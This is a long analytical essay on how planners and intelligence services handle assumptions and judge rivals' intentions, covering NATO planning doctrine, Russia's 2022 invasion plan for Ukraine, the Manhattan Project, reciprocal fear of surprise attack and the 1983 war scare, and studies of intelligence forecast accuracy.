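### What planners should do with an assumption

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) allows planners to make assumptions where they lack information, for example about how others will react to the alliance's involvement. An assumption must be logical, realistic and necessary for planning to continue. Planners may not assume away a critical problem, such as an enemy capability they cannot counter, or assume unrealistic successes for their own side. They must check whether each assumption creates a risk. If an assumption proves false, they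 need a *branch plan*, an alternative for that situation.

Suppose planners assume that a neighbouring country will let their troops cross its territory. The assumption is realistic if the country has done so before, and necessary if the planners cannot choose a route without it. They should record the risk of a refusal, work out a route by sea, and ask intelligence officers to watch for signs that the neighbour is wavering. They should set a date by which the commander must choose between the routes. In NATO's system, the commander personally approves a list of the most important things to find out, and the staff link these to the decisions that depend on them.

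American teaching is similar. Small Wars Journal's *Facts and Assumptions at the Theater Strategic and Operational Levels of War*, a primer for planners, advises keeping the list of assumptions short and asking what would happen if each one failed, in order to identify possible branch plans. Marine Corps University's *3-21 Assumptions* teaches officers to send their assumptions to the higher headquarters so that the senior commander knows what risks a subordinate is accepting. Plans can include assumptions, but the orders that set troops moving should not, because by then the assumptions have become risks.

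These rules have weak points. A planner who thinks the enemy is weak will consider that a realistic assumption. NATO planners also write down their assumptions before they work out possible courses of action, when they cannot yet judge how likely each risk is or how much it would matter. They have to assess the risks later, when they are busier and more attached to the plan. Assumptions from above are probably the hardest to test. A colonel can ask headquarters to confirm that a port is open, but cannot easily ask a president to confirm that a country's people will welcome an invasion.

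### Russia's assumptions about Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 with a plan to defeat it in ten days and annex it by August. The most detailed account of the plan is *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia’s Invasion of Ukraine* (Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues, 2022), which draws on captured Russian orders and data from Ukraine's General Staff. Much of the data is still secret, so outsiders cannot check much of the report. Two of its four authors took part in Ukraine's wartime decisions, and they call the report testimony rather than scholarship. The captured orders are better evidence of what Russian units were ordered to do than of what Vladimir Putin believed.

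The assumption about Ukrainian society came largely from the FSB, Russia's security service. In July 2021 the FSB enlarged one of its sections into a directorate to plan the occupation. The directorate used extensive surveys in which most Ukrainians appeared politically apathetic, distrustful of their leaders and worried mainly about the economy. Also that July, Putin published an essay claiming that Ukrainians felt warmly towards Russia and that only a foreign-controlled government in Kyiv kept the two peoples apart.

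The surveys could not show whether people would resist, since people who distrust their politicians may still fight an invader. It is also unclear whether the surveys influenced Putin or whether the FSB picked out the findings that suited him. Officials who had just been given a larger department to run an occupation had little reason to report that the occupation would fail.

General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff, told foreign officers that he commanded the second most powerful army in the world, and told British officers that Russia had reached conventional parity with the United States. His assurances about the army's strength made the security services more confident in their plan.

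The Kremlin drew conclusions about the West from a mobilisation exercise in the spring of 2021. When Russian troops gathered near Ukraine, Western governments correctly dismissed the threat because the troops lacked the support units needed for an invasion and the Kremlin was not preparing Russian opinion for war. But the Russians concluded that they could bring up the support units faster than the West could bring help, and that Western governments would react too late if they waited for those signs.

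From these beliefs the planners derived four main assumptions:

- A fast invasion would make any international response irrelevant.
- Once Ukraine's leaders were gone, pro-Russian Ukrainians would speak up for the occupation.
- Whoever controlled heating, electricity and money would control the apathetic majority.
- The Russian army could beat the Ukrainian army.

A plan that needs several assumptions to be true can be more likely to fail than succeed, even if each assumption is probably true. If each of four independent assumptions has an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 41 percent. The Russian assumptions were not independent, because most of them relied on speed, so they were more likely to all hold or all fail together.

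### How the assumptions shaped the invasion

Russian planners expected their troops to do more policing than fighting. They sent columns towards Kyiv down both banks of the Dnipro, while other forces attacked from Crimea and tried to surround the Ukrainian army in the eastern region of Donbas. Many units had orders to drive in road-march formation and go around any resistance. Riot police would deal with protests. Russian forces spared power stations and railways in their missile strikes because the occupiers would need them. A schedule that Ukrainians captured from the 1st Guards Tank Army said that its soldiers would be dealing with "individual scattered units" of the Ukrainian forces by the tenth day.

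The planners also decided that Ukraine could raise only 40,000 extra troops. Zabrodskyi and colleagues think they based this figure on the expected speed of the invasion rather than on a study of how many people Ukraine could mobilise. The reasoning was circular, because the expectation of a quick victory itself depended on Ukraine being unable to mobilise. Ukraine had a great many trained people to call on, because low pay had driven soldiers out of the army for years. Their departure left units short of specialists but meant there were many veterans among civilians.

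Secrecy made these mistakes harder to catch. A very small group drew up the plan, and even some deputy heads of General Staff branches learned of the invasion only days before it began. No independent team seems to have looked for flaws in the plan, which contained no alternative courses of action and no points at which commanders should check whether it was working. Experts who contributed technical judgements often did not know what the judgements were for, so they could not have warned that the force was too small or was attacking in too many directions.

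The planners' one sound reason for secrecy was to surprise Ukraine, and they largely did. North of Kyiv the Russians outnumbered the defenders by twelve to one. But most units received their orders a day or less before crossing the border. They set off short of ammunition, fuel and food, with maps so old that whole towns were missing. Many soldiers drove into Ukrainian towns with their weapons unloaded.

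### What happened when Ukrainians fought back

For the first three days, Russian commanders tended to assume that whatever they had ordered had succeeded. After striking Ukraine's air defences, they sent aircraft out without jamming equipment because they thought it was no longer needed. They told their own air-defence crews to treat any aircraft overhead as friendly, which helped Ukrainian pilots bomb Russian columns.

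Ukrainians learned to take advantage of this. After Russian missiles wrecked some aircraft hangars, they photographed the damage, printed the pictures on large sheets and parked aircraft underneath. Russian analysts studying images of the airfields mistook the sheets for ruins. When aircraft kept flying from the airfields, the Russians debated whether Ukraine had built underground shelters.

By the third day Russian commanders could see that the plan had gone badly wrong. The air force changed its tactics almost at once, and the navy called off a landing near Odesa. Both could do this fairly easily because their crews were at safe bases or at sea. But the ground forces were strung out along Ukrainian roads with poor communications and no other plan. Near Mykolaiv, in the south, they kept following the order to go around resistance, which spread them thinly and gave the Ukrainians time to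 raise more units. The Russians there stopped pushing west only after weeks of fighting. The forces around Kyiv regained some order only towards the end of March, when senior officers came forward to find out what was happening. Those forces withdrew soon afterwards.

The assumption about the West failed along with the timetable. Western help might well have come too late for a ten-day war, but in a longer one foreign governments could replace what Ukraine had used up. By June, Ukraine was so short of ammunition that Russian guns were firing ten times as much as Ukrainian guns, and Ukraine depended on its partners to keep fighting.

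Russian forces did better where they expected a fight. They anticipated fierce resistance at Mariupol, prepared for it and surrounded the city. But Mariupol was also close to territory Russia already held, which made the attack easier to supply, so preparation may not be the only reason it went better than the attack on Kyiv.

The assumption of weak resistance cannot explain the whole failure. CSIS's *Russia's Ill-Fated Invasion of Ukraine* attributes the failure to poor planning, logistical problems and low readiness. Some of the supply problems followed from expecting a short war, but Russia would have had others under any plan. It assembled its battalion groups from soldiers and commanders, about half of whom had barely met. Winning by speed was also not an absurd idea, since Kherson and Melitopol fell with little fighting even though their people had not asked for Russian rule.

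Zabrodskyi and colleagues argue that the FSB's misreading of Ukrainian society did much less damage than the planners' failure to ask what would happen if they were wrong. This distinction between the two errors may be too sharp, because a planner who had seriously considered nationwide resistance would have needed far more troops and might have concluded that Russia should not invade.

### Who saw the invasion coming?

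By late 2021 American and British intelligence had concluded that Putin was preparing a large invasion of Ukraine, and both governments said so publicly in the following weeks. Many of their allies were sceptical. General Thierry Burkhard, then head of the French armed forces, told *Le Monde* in March 2022 that French intelligence had expected the conquest of Ukraine to be monstrously costly and thought Russia had other options. The French were right about the cost but wrongly assumed that Putin expected it too.

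Ukraine's own intelligence services made a related mistake when they expected the main attack in Donbas, despite their partners' warnings that it would target Kyiv. They had counted the Russian troops north of the capital, correctly judged that there were too few to surround and take it, and concluded that the force was a diversion. The Russians had sent so few because they did not expect to have to fight for the city.

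Intercepted communications seemed to confirm the Ukrainian view. The Russian soldiers in Belarus did not think they were going to war, and nobody had prepared them for one, so the warnings about Kyiv looked like the product of a Russian influence campaign. Like the Egyptian officers of 1973, the soldiers were sincere because their superiors had not told them what was planned.

The Americans and British had better evidence about Russia's leadership. They told Ukraine what they knew of high-level Russian discussions about Kyiv, but the Ukrainians gave more weight to what they could see and hear of the units on the border. The Western sources are still secret, so it is hard to say how much of the difference in assessment came from good judgement and how much from good access. Allies who received some of the same reports still doubted them, and several remembered the American claims about Iraqi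 weapons in 2003.

The Americans read Russia's intentions correctly but misjudged how the war would go. Many officials in Washington expected Kyiv to fall within days. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, who headed the Defense Intelligence Agency, made much the same mistake as the FSB when he questioned Ukraine's will to fight. In March 2022 he told senators that this had been a bad assessment on his part.

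Ukraine positioned its army according to its estimate of Russia's intentions. When the attack began, more than ten brigades, about half of Ukraine's manoeuvre forces, were in Donbas, where they were supposed to hold out for six weeks while the country mobilised. Kyiv had one manoeuvre brigade and two artillery brigades. The General Staff ordered a redeployment about seven hours before the attack, too late for many units to reach their positions. The army had studied how to defend every likely route, but it could not cover them all without full mobilisation, and mobilising for months against an attack that might not come would have been ruinous.

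Dispersing weapons and ammunition was one precaution that worked wherever the attack came. Ukraine began moving ammunition out of its main depots a week before the invasion, and dispersed its aircraft and mobile air defences in the last hours before it. In the first two days, Russia struck about 75 percent of the fixed air-defence sites but only about 10 percent of the mobile ones.

### The German bomb

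The Allies built the atomic bomb largely because they feared, with good reason, that Germany would get one first. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, Germany had some of the world's best physicists, and it had stopped selling uranium from the mines it had seized in Czechoslovakia. In 1942 Germany decided against an all-out effort to build a bomb and continued research on a much smaller scale, but the Allies did not know this.

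Late in 1943 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, helped to set up a unit, Alsos, to follow the advancing armies and find out how close the Germans were to building a bomb. In November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, read papers that a leading German physicist had left behind in Strasbourg. He concluded that Germany had no bomb and no prospect of making one soon. Groves wanted firmer proof, and got it in the spring of 1945 when Alsos captured the scientists and their unfinished reactor.

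The Manhattan Project continued. Goudsmit later recalled telling an army officer how wonderful it was that the United States would not have to use its own bomb. In his account, the officer replied that if the United States had such a weapon, it would use it. Alsos had answered Groves's question, but neither Groves nor President Roosevelt had made the project's future depend on the answer.

By then the project also had other purposes. In May 1943 the committee that oversaw it discussed dropping the first bomb on a Japanese fleet. One reason for preferring Japan was that if the bomb failed to explode, the Japanese would learn less from it than the Germans would. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan. Groves testified in 1954 that within about two weeks of taking charge he had come to see Russia as the enemy and had run the project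 on that basis. He said this at the height of the Cold War, when having suspected Moscow early was good for an officer's reputation, but in March 1945 he did have a German uranium plant bombed because it lay in the future Soviet zone.

Failure to correct the mistake only partly explains why the project continued. The United States was still at war with Japan, and a government might reasonably have wanted the bomb for that war alone. But by then the country had built whole towns and enormous factories for the project, which would eventually cost about two billion dollars. Officials who had committed so much to the bomb had a strong incentive to find another use for it.

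The physicist Joseph Rotblat had joined the project only because he feared a German bomb. When he learned in late 1944 that the Germans had given up on building one, he left. He later wrote that when he asked colleagues why they stayed, they most often said they were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some worried that leaving would damage their careers.

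## Can two sides' mistaken fears lead to war?

Most of the attacks described so far happened because somebody wanted them. But a war could also begin between two governments that would both prefer peace, if each thinks the other is about to attack and decides to strike first. The economist Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He compared it to a householder going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting an armed burglar. Both might prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he expects the other to.

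### When striking first looks safer

Suppose a government in a crisis can either strike first or wait. If it strikes first, the rival will hit back with whatever weapons it has left and do 60 units of damage. If it waits, it suffers 100 units of damage if the rival strikes and none if the rival does not. If the government thinks the rival will strike with probability *p*, the expected damage from waiting is 100*p*, so striking first looks better once *p* is above 60 percent. If a first strike would destroy more of the rival's weapons and so reduce the damage from retaliation to 30, the threshold falls to 30 percent.

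Suppose the rival faces the same costs, and each government sees a 20 percent chance that the other will attack. Neither has reason to strike. Then one puts its bombers on alert as a precaution. The other thinks an alert is three times as likely from a government that is planning an attack as from one that isn't, so by Bayes's rule its estimate rises to 43 percent. It puts its own bombers on alert, and the first government's estimate rises to 43 percent too. If each does something else that looks equally suspicious, such as moving warheads out of storage, both estimates reach 69 percent.

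| | Estimate of attack | If striking first costs 60 | If striking first costs 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any alert | 20% | Wait | Wait |
| After the rival's alert | 43% | Wait | Strike |
| After the rival moves warheads | 69% | Strike | Strike |

Neither government was planning an attack at the start, so both were wrong to suspect one. By the last row their suspicions are correct, because each is now frightened enough to strike. The spiral model describes a similar process, but in that model hostility usually builds over years, whereas alerts can follow each other within hours.

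A careful government would realise that the rival's alert was a response to its own, and would treat it as weaker evidence of a planned attack. This is only partly reassuring, since a frightened rival may strike too. Knowing that the rival could gain little by striking first would be more reassuring. If most of a country's missiles are hidden in submarines, for example, an attacker might still suffer a loss of 95, and would then have to be more than 95 percent sure that it was about to be attacked to justify striking first.

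Real leaders do not have these numbers. The calculation also treats damage a leader brings on his country by attacking as no worse than damage it suffers if he waits. A leader who thinks an attack is likely may still refuse to start a nuclear war that might otherwise never happen.

### Pre-emption in the two war plans

In a *first strike*, a government attacks a rival that is not about to attack it. In *pre-emption*, a government attacks because it believes its rival is about to. A government can use the same missiles for either, so an observer cannot tell from the weapons which one it plans. A government that pre-empts because of a false warning has launched a first strike.

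In the early 1990s, some analysts read newly available East German records of military exercises and concluded that the Warsaw Pact had planned a nuclear first strike. According to Burr and Savranskaya, the Pentagon's study of Soviet intentions rejected this reading because Pact planners had assumed that they would see NATO preparing to use nuclear weapons and would then try to strike before NATO could.

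The Americans also planned for pre-emption. A history of the war plan that guided them until the mid-1970s defines pre-emption as launching after "unequivocal strategic warning" of an impending attack. The word "unequivocal" was meant to limit the option, but governments rarely get such a warning. Stalin did not get one in 1941, and Israel got one only hours before the 1973 war.

In the 1960s Soviet commanders had a strong reason to pre-empt, because they could hardly retaliate. General Danilevich told Hines that crews needed five to six hours to fuel a missile and another two or three to fit its warhead. American missiles would have landed long before then. In the example's terms, the Soviet Union would have lost nearly everything by waiting if an attack came.

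However, slow missiles also made pre-emption difficult, since the Soviets would have needed at least seven hours' notice of an American attack. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, a former chief of the General Staff, said in 1991 that pre-emption had not been technically possible until very recently, and that the leaders would have taken too long to decide on it anyway. Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin opposed pre-emption so strongly that he forbade officials to discuss it, according to Soviet witnesses whom Burr and Savranskaya cite.

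### Waiting for the radar

Launch under attack gave Soviet leaders another choice. They could wait until enemy missiles were in the air before firing, so they had less need to guess what the enemy intended. By the mid-1970s they had faster missiles, new early-warning radars and a command system that could send an order from Moscow to every launch site in 13 seconds. Suppose that firing on warning would reduce the harm from an enemy attack from 100 to 70, perhaps because some of the missiles would destroy weapons the enemy had kept back. If the harm from striking first were 60, doing so would look better only when leaders put the chance of an enemy attack above 86 percent.

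They would have had very little time, though. Lecturers at the General Staff academy in 1973–75 taught that the warning system should inform the High Command of an attack within three or four minutes. A faulty sensor could then start a war, as a mistaken estimate might have done before.

Launch under attack may not have completely replaced pre-emption. Danilevich said that the Soviet Union had renounced pre-emption by 1980. But Viktor Surikov, who had been deputy director of the main missile research institute, said that the General Staff never really accepted absorbing a blow before replying, and that it went on planning to launch on warning, including warning that came before the Americans had fired. In the early 1980s Ustinov, the defence minister, had another institute model a strike on American silos by low-flying missiles. Its experts found that the strike would be too inaccurate and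 advised against planning it.

### Why Soviet planners expected a first strike

Almost all of Hines's Soviet witnesses said they had believed the United States was preparing to strike first. They cited the weakly protected American silos, accurate multiple warheads, and the American refusal to rule out using nuclear weapons first. They were especially worried about the Pershing II missiles that NATO began to deploy in 1983, which could hit Soviet command posts with very little warning.

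NATO wanted the Pershing II partly to counter the Soviet SS-20. Each side saw its own missile as protection and the other's as a threat.

American officials sometimes alarmed the Soviets while trying to deter them. In 1980 President Carter signed Presidential Directive 59, which changed American nuclear targeting. Officials leaked its main points to warn Soviet leaders that, if they attacked, the United States could destroy what they valued most, including their own hold on power. But Soviet planners interpreted the directive as a policy of killing the leadership in a surprise strike, even though Politburo members were far down the target list.

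Hines thinks Soviet fears deserve to be taken seriously. American forces were better prepared than Soviet forces to fight a nuclear war because they had more accurate weapons, better communications and more detailed plans for limited nuclear strikes. He also thinks neither side wanted a nuclear war. Soviet planners therefore made much the same mistake as many American analysts, by inferring an intention to attack from an ability to fight.

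### RYaN and Able Archer 83

In 1981 the KGB began a search for signs of a Western attack. It called the search RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". According to Jones, Blanton and Harper (2015), in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real*, RYaN apparently included a computer model with 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors. The model calculated that Soviet power had fallen to 45 percent of American power by 1984.

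Much of what Western governments learned about RYaN came from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British. He never believed an attack was coming, and his colleagues ignored Moscow's requests for evidence until they realised Moscow was serious. In the summer of 1983 they sent reports that he later thought might have added to the alarm there. Officials in Moscow could easily have mistaken these reports for independent evidence, although their own requests had prompted them.

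In November 1983, NATO staffs held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in the procedures for using nuclear weapons. *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) describes the imaginary war, in which fighting spread from Yemen and Soviet forces went on to take Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway. Changes that year included new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Some aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. The exercise was part of a larger series of manoeuvres, in which the United States had flown 19,000 soldiers to Europe in 170 flights under radio silence.

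Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on alert. A State Department *Editorial Note* includes an account by Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, then intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe. Fighter-bomber regiments in East Germany had orders to arm one squadron each and keep it ready to take off within 30 minutes. If every regiment did so, at least 108 aircraft were on alert. One squadron asked to leave off its jamming equipment because of an unexpected weight and balance problem. Perroots's analysts concluded that the squadron was loading weapons it had never carried before, presumably for war.

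General Billy Minter, who commanded the American air forces, asked Perroots whether to raise their own alert level. Perroots advised him to wait because there was too little evidence. Perroots learned only later, from an intercept report, that the Soviet air units in Poland had prepared for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. He wrote in 1989 that he was not sure what he would have advised if he had known this at the time.

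According to Gordievsky, KGB analysts had predicted that NATO would attack from an alert stage called State Orange, which the exercise simulated. If Minter had put real aircraft on alert, Soviet officers might have seen the sign they were looking for, as in the second row of the table. Perroots helped keep things calm partly because he did not know how worried he should be.

### How close was war?

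In 1984 American intelligence agencies twice concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war. They dismissed Soviet talk of war as propaganda, meant partly to turn foreign opinion against American policy. But after examining hundreds of documents and more than 75 interviews, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, concluded in 1990 that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger". It also accused the agencies of assuming that because Americans knew the United States had no plans to start a war, Soviet leaders would know it too.

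Miles argues that the danger has been greatly exaggerated. He says RYaN was "nowhere near operational" in November 1983 and the Warsaw Pact's observers watched the exercise calmly. He draws on political, military and intelligence archives in the former Eastern bloc, which gave him more of the Eastern side's own records than the board had. The board worked mainly from Western intelligence files, which included KGB documents supplied by Gordievsky and reports of what Soviet forces had done. But the observers' calm would not rule out worry among the few people in Moscow who could order a nuclear attack.

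The clearest disagreement over evidence is about the air alert. The analysts of 1984 argued that if Soviet leaders had really expected an attack, they would have alerted much more than selected air units. Perroots was not convinced, because the Americans had not been looking hard for other signs. They took about a week to notice that Soviet aircraft in central Europe had stopped flying, partly because a weekend and a Soviet holiday seemed to explain the pause. The board also found that the analysts had never specified which precautions they would expect a frightened Soviet Union to take.

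The board wrote that some Soviet forces seemed to be preparing "to preempt or counterattack". An armed aircraft on 30-minute alert could do either, so the alert doesn't show how close anyone came to ordering an attack. The alert began on the evening of 2 November, before the exercise even by Perroots's dating. Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017) uses an American after-action report to correct a historian who had dated the exercise to 2–11 November. Because the alert began early, it looks more like a precaution against an expected event than a sudden panic.

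Akhromeev, a senior General Staff officer in 1983, told Hines that nobody had thought war was imminent. He accused Gordievsky of inventing the scare to improve his standing in the West, and said the General Staff would not have told a KGB officer its secrets. That may be true, but Gordievsky was describing the KGB's own orders. He knew nothing about the air alert, which the Americans learned of from intercepts. Most of those intercepts were still secret when Jones and colleagues published the board's report.

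This evidence suggests that some Soviet officials were genuinely afraid and some commanders took precautions. There is no good evidence that Soviet leaders came close to ordering a pre-emptive strike. It is harder to say what they would have done if the Americans had also raised their alert.

Ronald Reagan took the Soviets' fear seriously at least some of the time. A week after the exercise, he wrote in his diary that they were so "paranoid about being attacked" that the United States ought to tell them nobody intended to attack. Robert McFarlane, his national security adviser, later said that Reagan also suspected the Soviets of pretending to be afraid. McFarlane denied that the war scare prompted Reagan's more conciliatory policy of 1984, which he said Reagan had long planned.

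### Did misjudgment drive the arms race?

Even if mutual fear never brought the two countries close to war, it might have led them to build more weapons. Hines doubts that American misjudgments had much effect of this kind. He thinks the Soviet Union would have kept building even if the United States had held back, because Soviet factories needed orders and Soviet leaders wanted superiority. He accepts that exaggerated estimates of Soviet aggressiveness encouraged American weapons programmes, but thinks the size of the Soviet arsenal would have forced the United States to respond whatever the Soviets meant to do with it.

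His case is stronger for the Soviet Union, where he had witnesses from inside the system, than for the United States. His claim that better estimates would have led to much the same American forces is a guess.

Hines accepts that on technology the Soviets did react to what they thought the Americans were doing. They were quick to develop multiple warheads once the United States had them. They built the Buran space shuttle, over the defence ministry's objections, because they wrongly believed the American shuttle was a military system.

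Garthoff thinks American estimates had more influence. Soviet intentions and forces could change in response to American policy, so an estimate that influenced the policy could help create the threat it described.

He shows that between 1955 and 1957, American analysts projected a Soviet force of 700 to 800 heavy bombers, but the Soviet Union never had more than about 150, plus 50 fitted out as tankers. The projections caused a public outcry over a "bomber gap", and then overestimates of Soviet missiles caused another over a "missile gap".

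For such mistakes to have fed the arms race, they must also have led the United States to build more weapons, and the Soviet Union must have built more in response. The dates fit, since the big Soviet missile build-up came in the later 1960s, after the American scares. Danilevich also told Hines that the fear of falling behind had sped up the development of Soviet intercontinental missiles. But the Soviet Union had so few of these missiles in 1961 that it had good reason to build more regardless of what American analysts said. Garthoff says that most of the other mistaken estimates of the 1950s had no important influence on policy.

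Garthoff and Hines may each be right about a different period. Soviet leaders had more reason to respond to American arms building in the late 1950s and early 1960s, when they were far behind, than later, when they had more than a thousand missiles. Hines claims that Soviet arms building was unresponsive only from the mid-1960s to the early 1980s.

He also thinks Soviet fear of nuclear war gave American leaders a wide margin for error. In a 1972 exercise, Soviet leaders heard that a simulated American strike had killed 80 million people and destroyed 85 percent of the country's industry. When Brezhnev had to press a button to order retaliation, he went pale and repeatedly asked his defence minister whether this was definitely an exercise. A leader this reluctant would probably strike first only if he thought the chance of an attack was far higher than 60 percent.

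A crisis could have been more dangerous because Soviet officers doubted that their command system would survive a first strike. Three Soviet institutes feared that it could launch only a very small fraction of the surviving missiles. Many American officials thought the Soviets were unlikely to pre-empt, so they might have raised their own alert level without realising how it would look in Moscow. Hines believes that after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, both governments carefully avoided any confrontation that might lead to nuclear war, so they never found out how wide the margin of safety was.

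## What makes assessments of intentions more accurate?

After a bad surprise, governments tend to reorganise their intelligence services. Richard Betts, a political scientist and former US National Security Council staff member, argued in 1978 that no reorganisation could rule out another surprise. Other researchers have since counted how often intelligence forecasts come true. The forecasts were more accurate than Betts's argument might suggest, but most were about things easier to predict than a rival's intentions.

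### Betts's case for pessimism

*Are Intelligence Failures Inevitable?* (Trujillo, 2012) summarises three obstacles that Betts saw to accurate analysis. First, the evidence is ambiguous, because analysts have either too little or so much that it conflicts. Second, analysts respond by hedging, which lets a leader pick out the parts of an estimate that suit the policy he already favours. Third, reforms decay, because they take time and money and officials drop them if they see no benefit.

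Betts thought the worst mistakes usually came from leaders, whose preconceptions reorganisation cannot change. Leaders also have little time to read. In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, he recalls that even as a junior member of the National Security Council's staff he could not read all the intelligence relevant to his own work.

He also argued that the usual reforms replace one error with another. *Worst-case analysis*, which treats every threat as real, is expensive, and repeated false alarms make people less sensitive to true ones. After Israel's false alarm in May 1973, David Elazar, the chief of staff, lost credibility with the intelligence officers he had disagreed with and complained that he could no longer argue effectively against them.

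In 1972, Alexander George proposed *multiple advocacy*, in which rival experts argue their cases in front of the leader. He required that the experts be roughly equal in power, information and skill. Betts replied that equality would strengthen wrong arguments as well as right ones, and that a leader who is not an expert has trouble choosing between experts.

In *devil's advocacy*, someone argues against the prevailing view whether or not he believes the argument. Colleagues can dismiss the argument because someone was required to make it, and they may then pay less attention to a person who sincerely disagrees.

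Betts describes two crises in which officials made opposite mistakes. Before the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, officials disregarded warning signs because analysts had concluded that war was unlikely. In the Cyprus crisis of 1974, American leaders concentrated on the latest raw reports and neglected the finished analysis. A rule that leaders should trust their analysts would have helped in the Cyprus crisis but done harm in 1973.

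Overseers of American intelligence have alternated between wanting to restrict information and wanting to share it. After Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, was found to be spying for Moscow, they wanted fewer people to see information about secret operations. After the attacks of September 2001, they wanted agencies to share more, as the Federation of American Scientists' *In Print* (2007) notes in a review of a book by Betts.

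Borrowing another country's institutions may not help. After the 1973 war, reformers proposed six changes to Israeli intelligence, including a central evaluation unit. The United States had, or had recently had, a counterpart to each, and it had also failed to foresee the war.

Betts accepted that modest reforms could make errors less frequent, and insisted only that some failures would remain. This is hard to deny, since anyone who makes enough forecasts about an uncertain world will get some wrong. His claim does not settle how often intelligence services fail, or whether some methods fail less often than others.

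### Counting forecasts

Most intelligence organisations do not track the accuracy of their forecasts, according to *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021). A Canadian government unit that assesses the Middle East and Africa is an exception. In internal drafts, its analysts gave most of their forecasts a probability on a scale from 0 to 10, but they left these numbers out of the finished reports.

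In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) compared 1,514 forecasts made by 15 Canadian intelligence analysts between 2005 and 2011 with what happened. In 94 percent of cases, the analysts had given a probability above 50 percent to an event that happened or below 50 percent to one that did not. The *Brier score*, a finer measure, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The analysts scored 0.074.

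A forecaster is well *calibrated* if, for example, events given a 75 percent chance happen about 75 percent of the time. The Canadian analysts came fairly close, but they were too cautious, especially on difficult and important questions. Mandel and Barnes could considerably improve the match between forecasts and outcomes by treating every 7.5 out of 10 as a 9 and every 9 as a certainty. They suggest that the analysts were careful because they had to defend their forecasts to managers and other sceptical readers. Managers also reviewed the drafts, and other experts often commented on them, so few forecasts were one person's work.

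In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) later examined 3,622 forecasts. For the 2,013 they could score, they translated words such as "likely" into numbers. These forecasts were again accurate but too cautious. The analysts did as well on the reports' key judgments as they did overall, so easy topics were probably not the main reason for their success.

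Some forecasts in the first study concerned intentions. In one, an analyst gave 1 chance in 10 that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. But Mandel and Barnes did not score such forecasts separately, and they left out many judgments in which intentions matter most. About 15 percent of the judgments in the reports were conditional, predicting what would happen if something else happened first. Another 25 percent were explanations. If an analyst writes that a country is massing troops because it fears an attack, later events may not clearly prove that explanation right or wrong.

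Surprise attacks are also so rare that an average score is a poor measure of how well analysts predict them. Suppose an analyst gives an attack a 2 percent chance every month for fifty months, and the attack comes in the last month. Her forecasts are perfectly calibrated, because they imply one attack in fifty months. Her Brier score is about 0.02, much better than the Canadians', but she gave no useful warning of the attack.

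Mandel and Barnes also measured *discrimination*, which is how well forecasters separate what will happen from what will not. The analyst in the example would score zero. The Canadians did very well, though on a set of forecasts in which roughly half the events happened. Even so, in about 90 of their 1,514 forecasts they judged likely something that did not happen, or unlikely something that did. This is compatible with Betts's argument, since one of those 90 could be the attack.

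American results are less encouraging. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) describes two small studies. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner examined 99 forecasts by American analysts and found them poorly calibrated overall, too confident on some subjects and too cautious on others. Nicholas Miller examined 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation in National Intelligence Estimates. Early judgments were quite overconfident, but the estimates improved over time. Miller's study is closer to the question of intentions, because a government has to decide to build a bomb.

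Stastny and Lehner also compared intelligence reports with a prediction market run inside the American intelligence agencies, and found the market more accurate. They had people read each report and estimate the probability it implied. A reply, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, objects that these estimates closely tracked the readers' own opinions, so they may not reflect what the reports meant. The readers' personal forecasts, made after reading the reports, were slightly more accurate than the market's.

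### Overconfident officials

Friedman surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners who were attending advanced military courses. They each read 30 to 40 statements, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and estimated the chance that each one was true. When they gave a statement a 90 percent chance of being true, it was true only 57 percent of the time. Ninety-six percent of them would have done better if they had been less certain about every statement.

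These officials were far too confident, while the Canadian analysts were too cautious. Working conditions probably explain much of the difference. The analysts wrote about regions they specialised in, and colleagues checked their drafts, whereas the officials quickly answered a survey on many subjects. Friedman accepts that he measured intuition, but argues that it still matters because leaders often act on it, as George W. Bush's administration did when it assumed that American forces could easily stabilise Iraq.

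Volunteers in a forecasting tournament were also overconfident, but less so than the officials. The Good Judgment Project collected nearly a million forecasts about world politics from thousands of people. Events they gave a 95 percent chance happened about 85 percent of the time, and a small group of "superforecasters" was highly accurate. But tournament questions need outcomes that everyone can check, and a forecaster can correctly predict that troops will cross a border without knowing why the government sent them.

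Friedman's officials were also more likely to believe a false statement than to reject a true one. Statements they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time, a gap of 22 points, while statements they gave a 90 percent chance were true 57 percent of the time, a gap of 33 points. The wording of a question about a rival may therefore influence the answer. An official may be too ready to say yes both when asked whether Hamas is deterred and when asked whether it is planning an invasion. Friedman recommends that analysts always consider several hypotheses.

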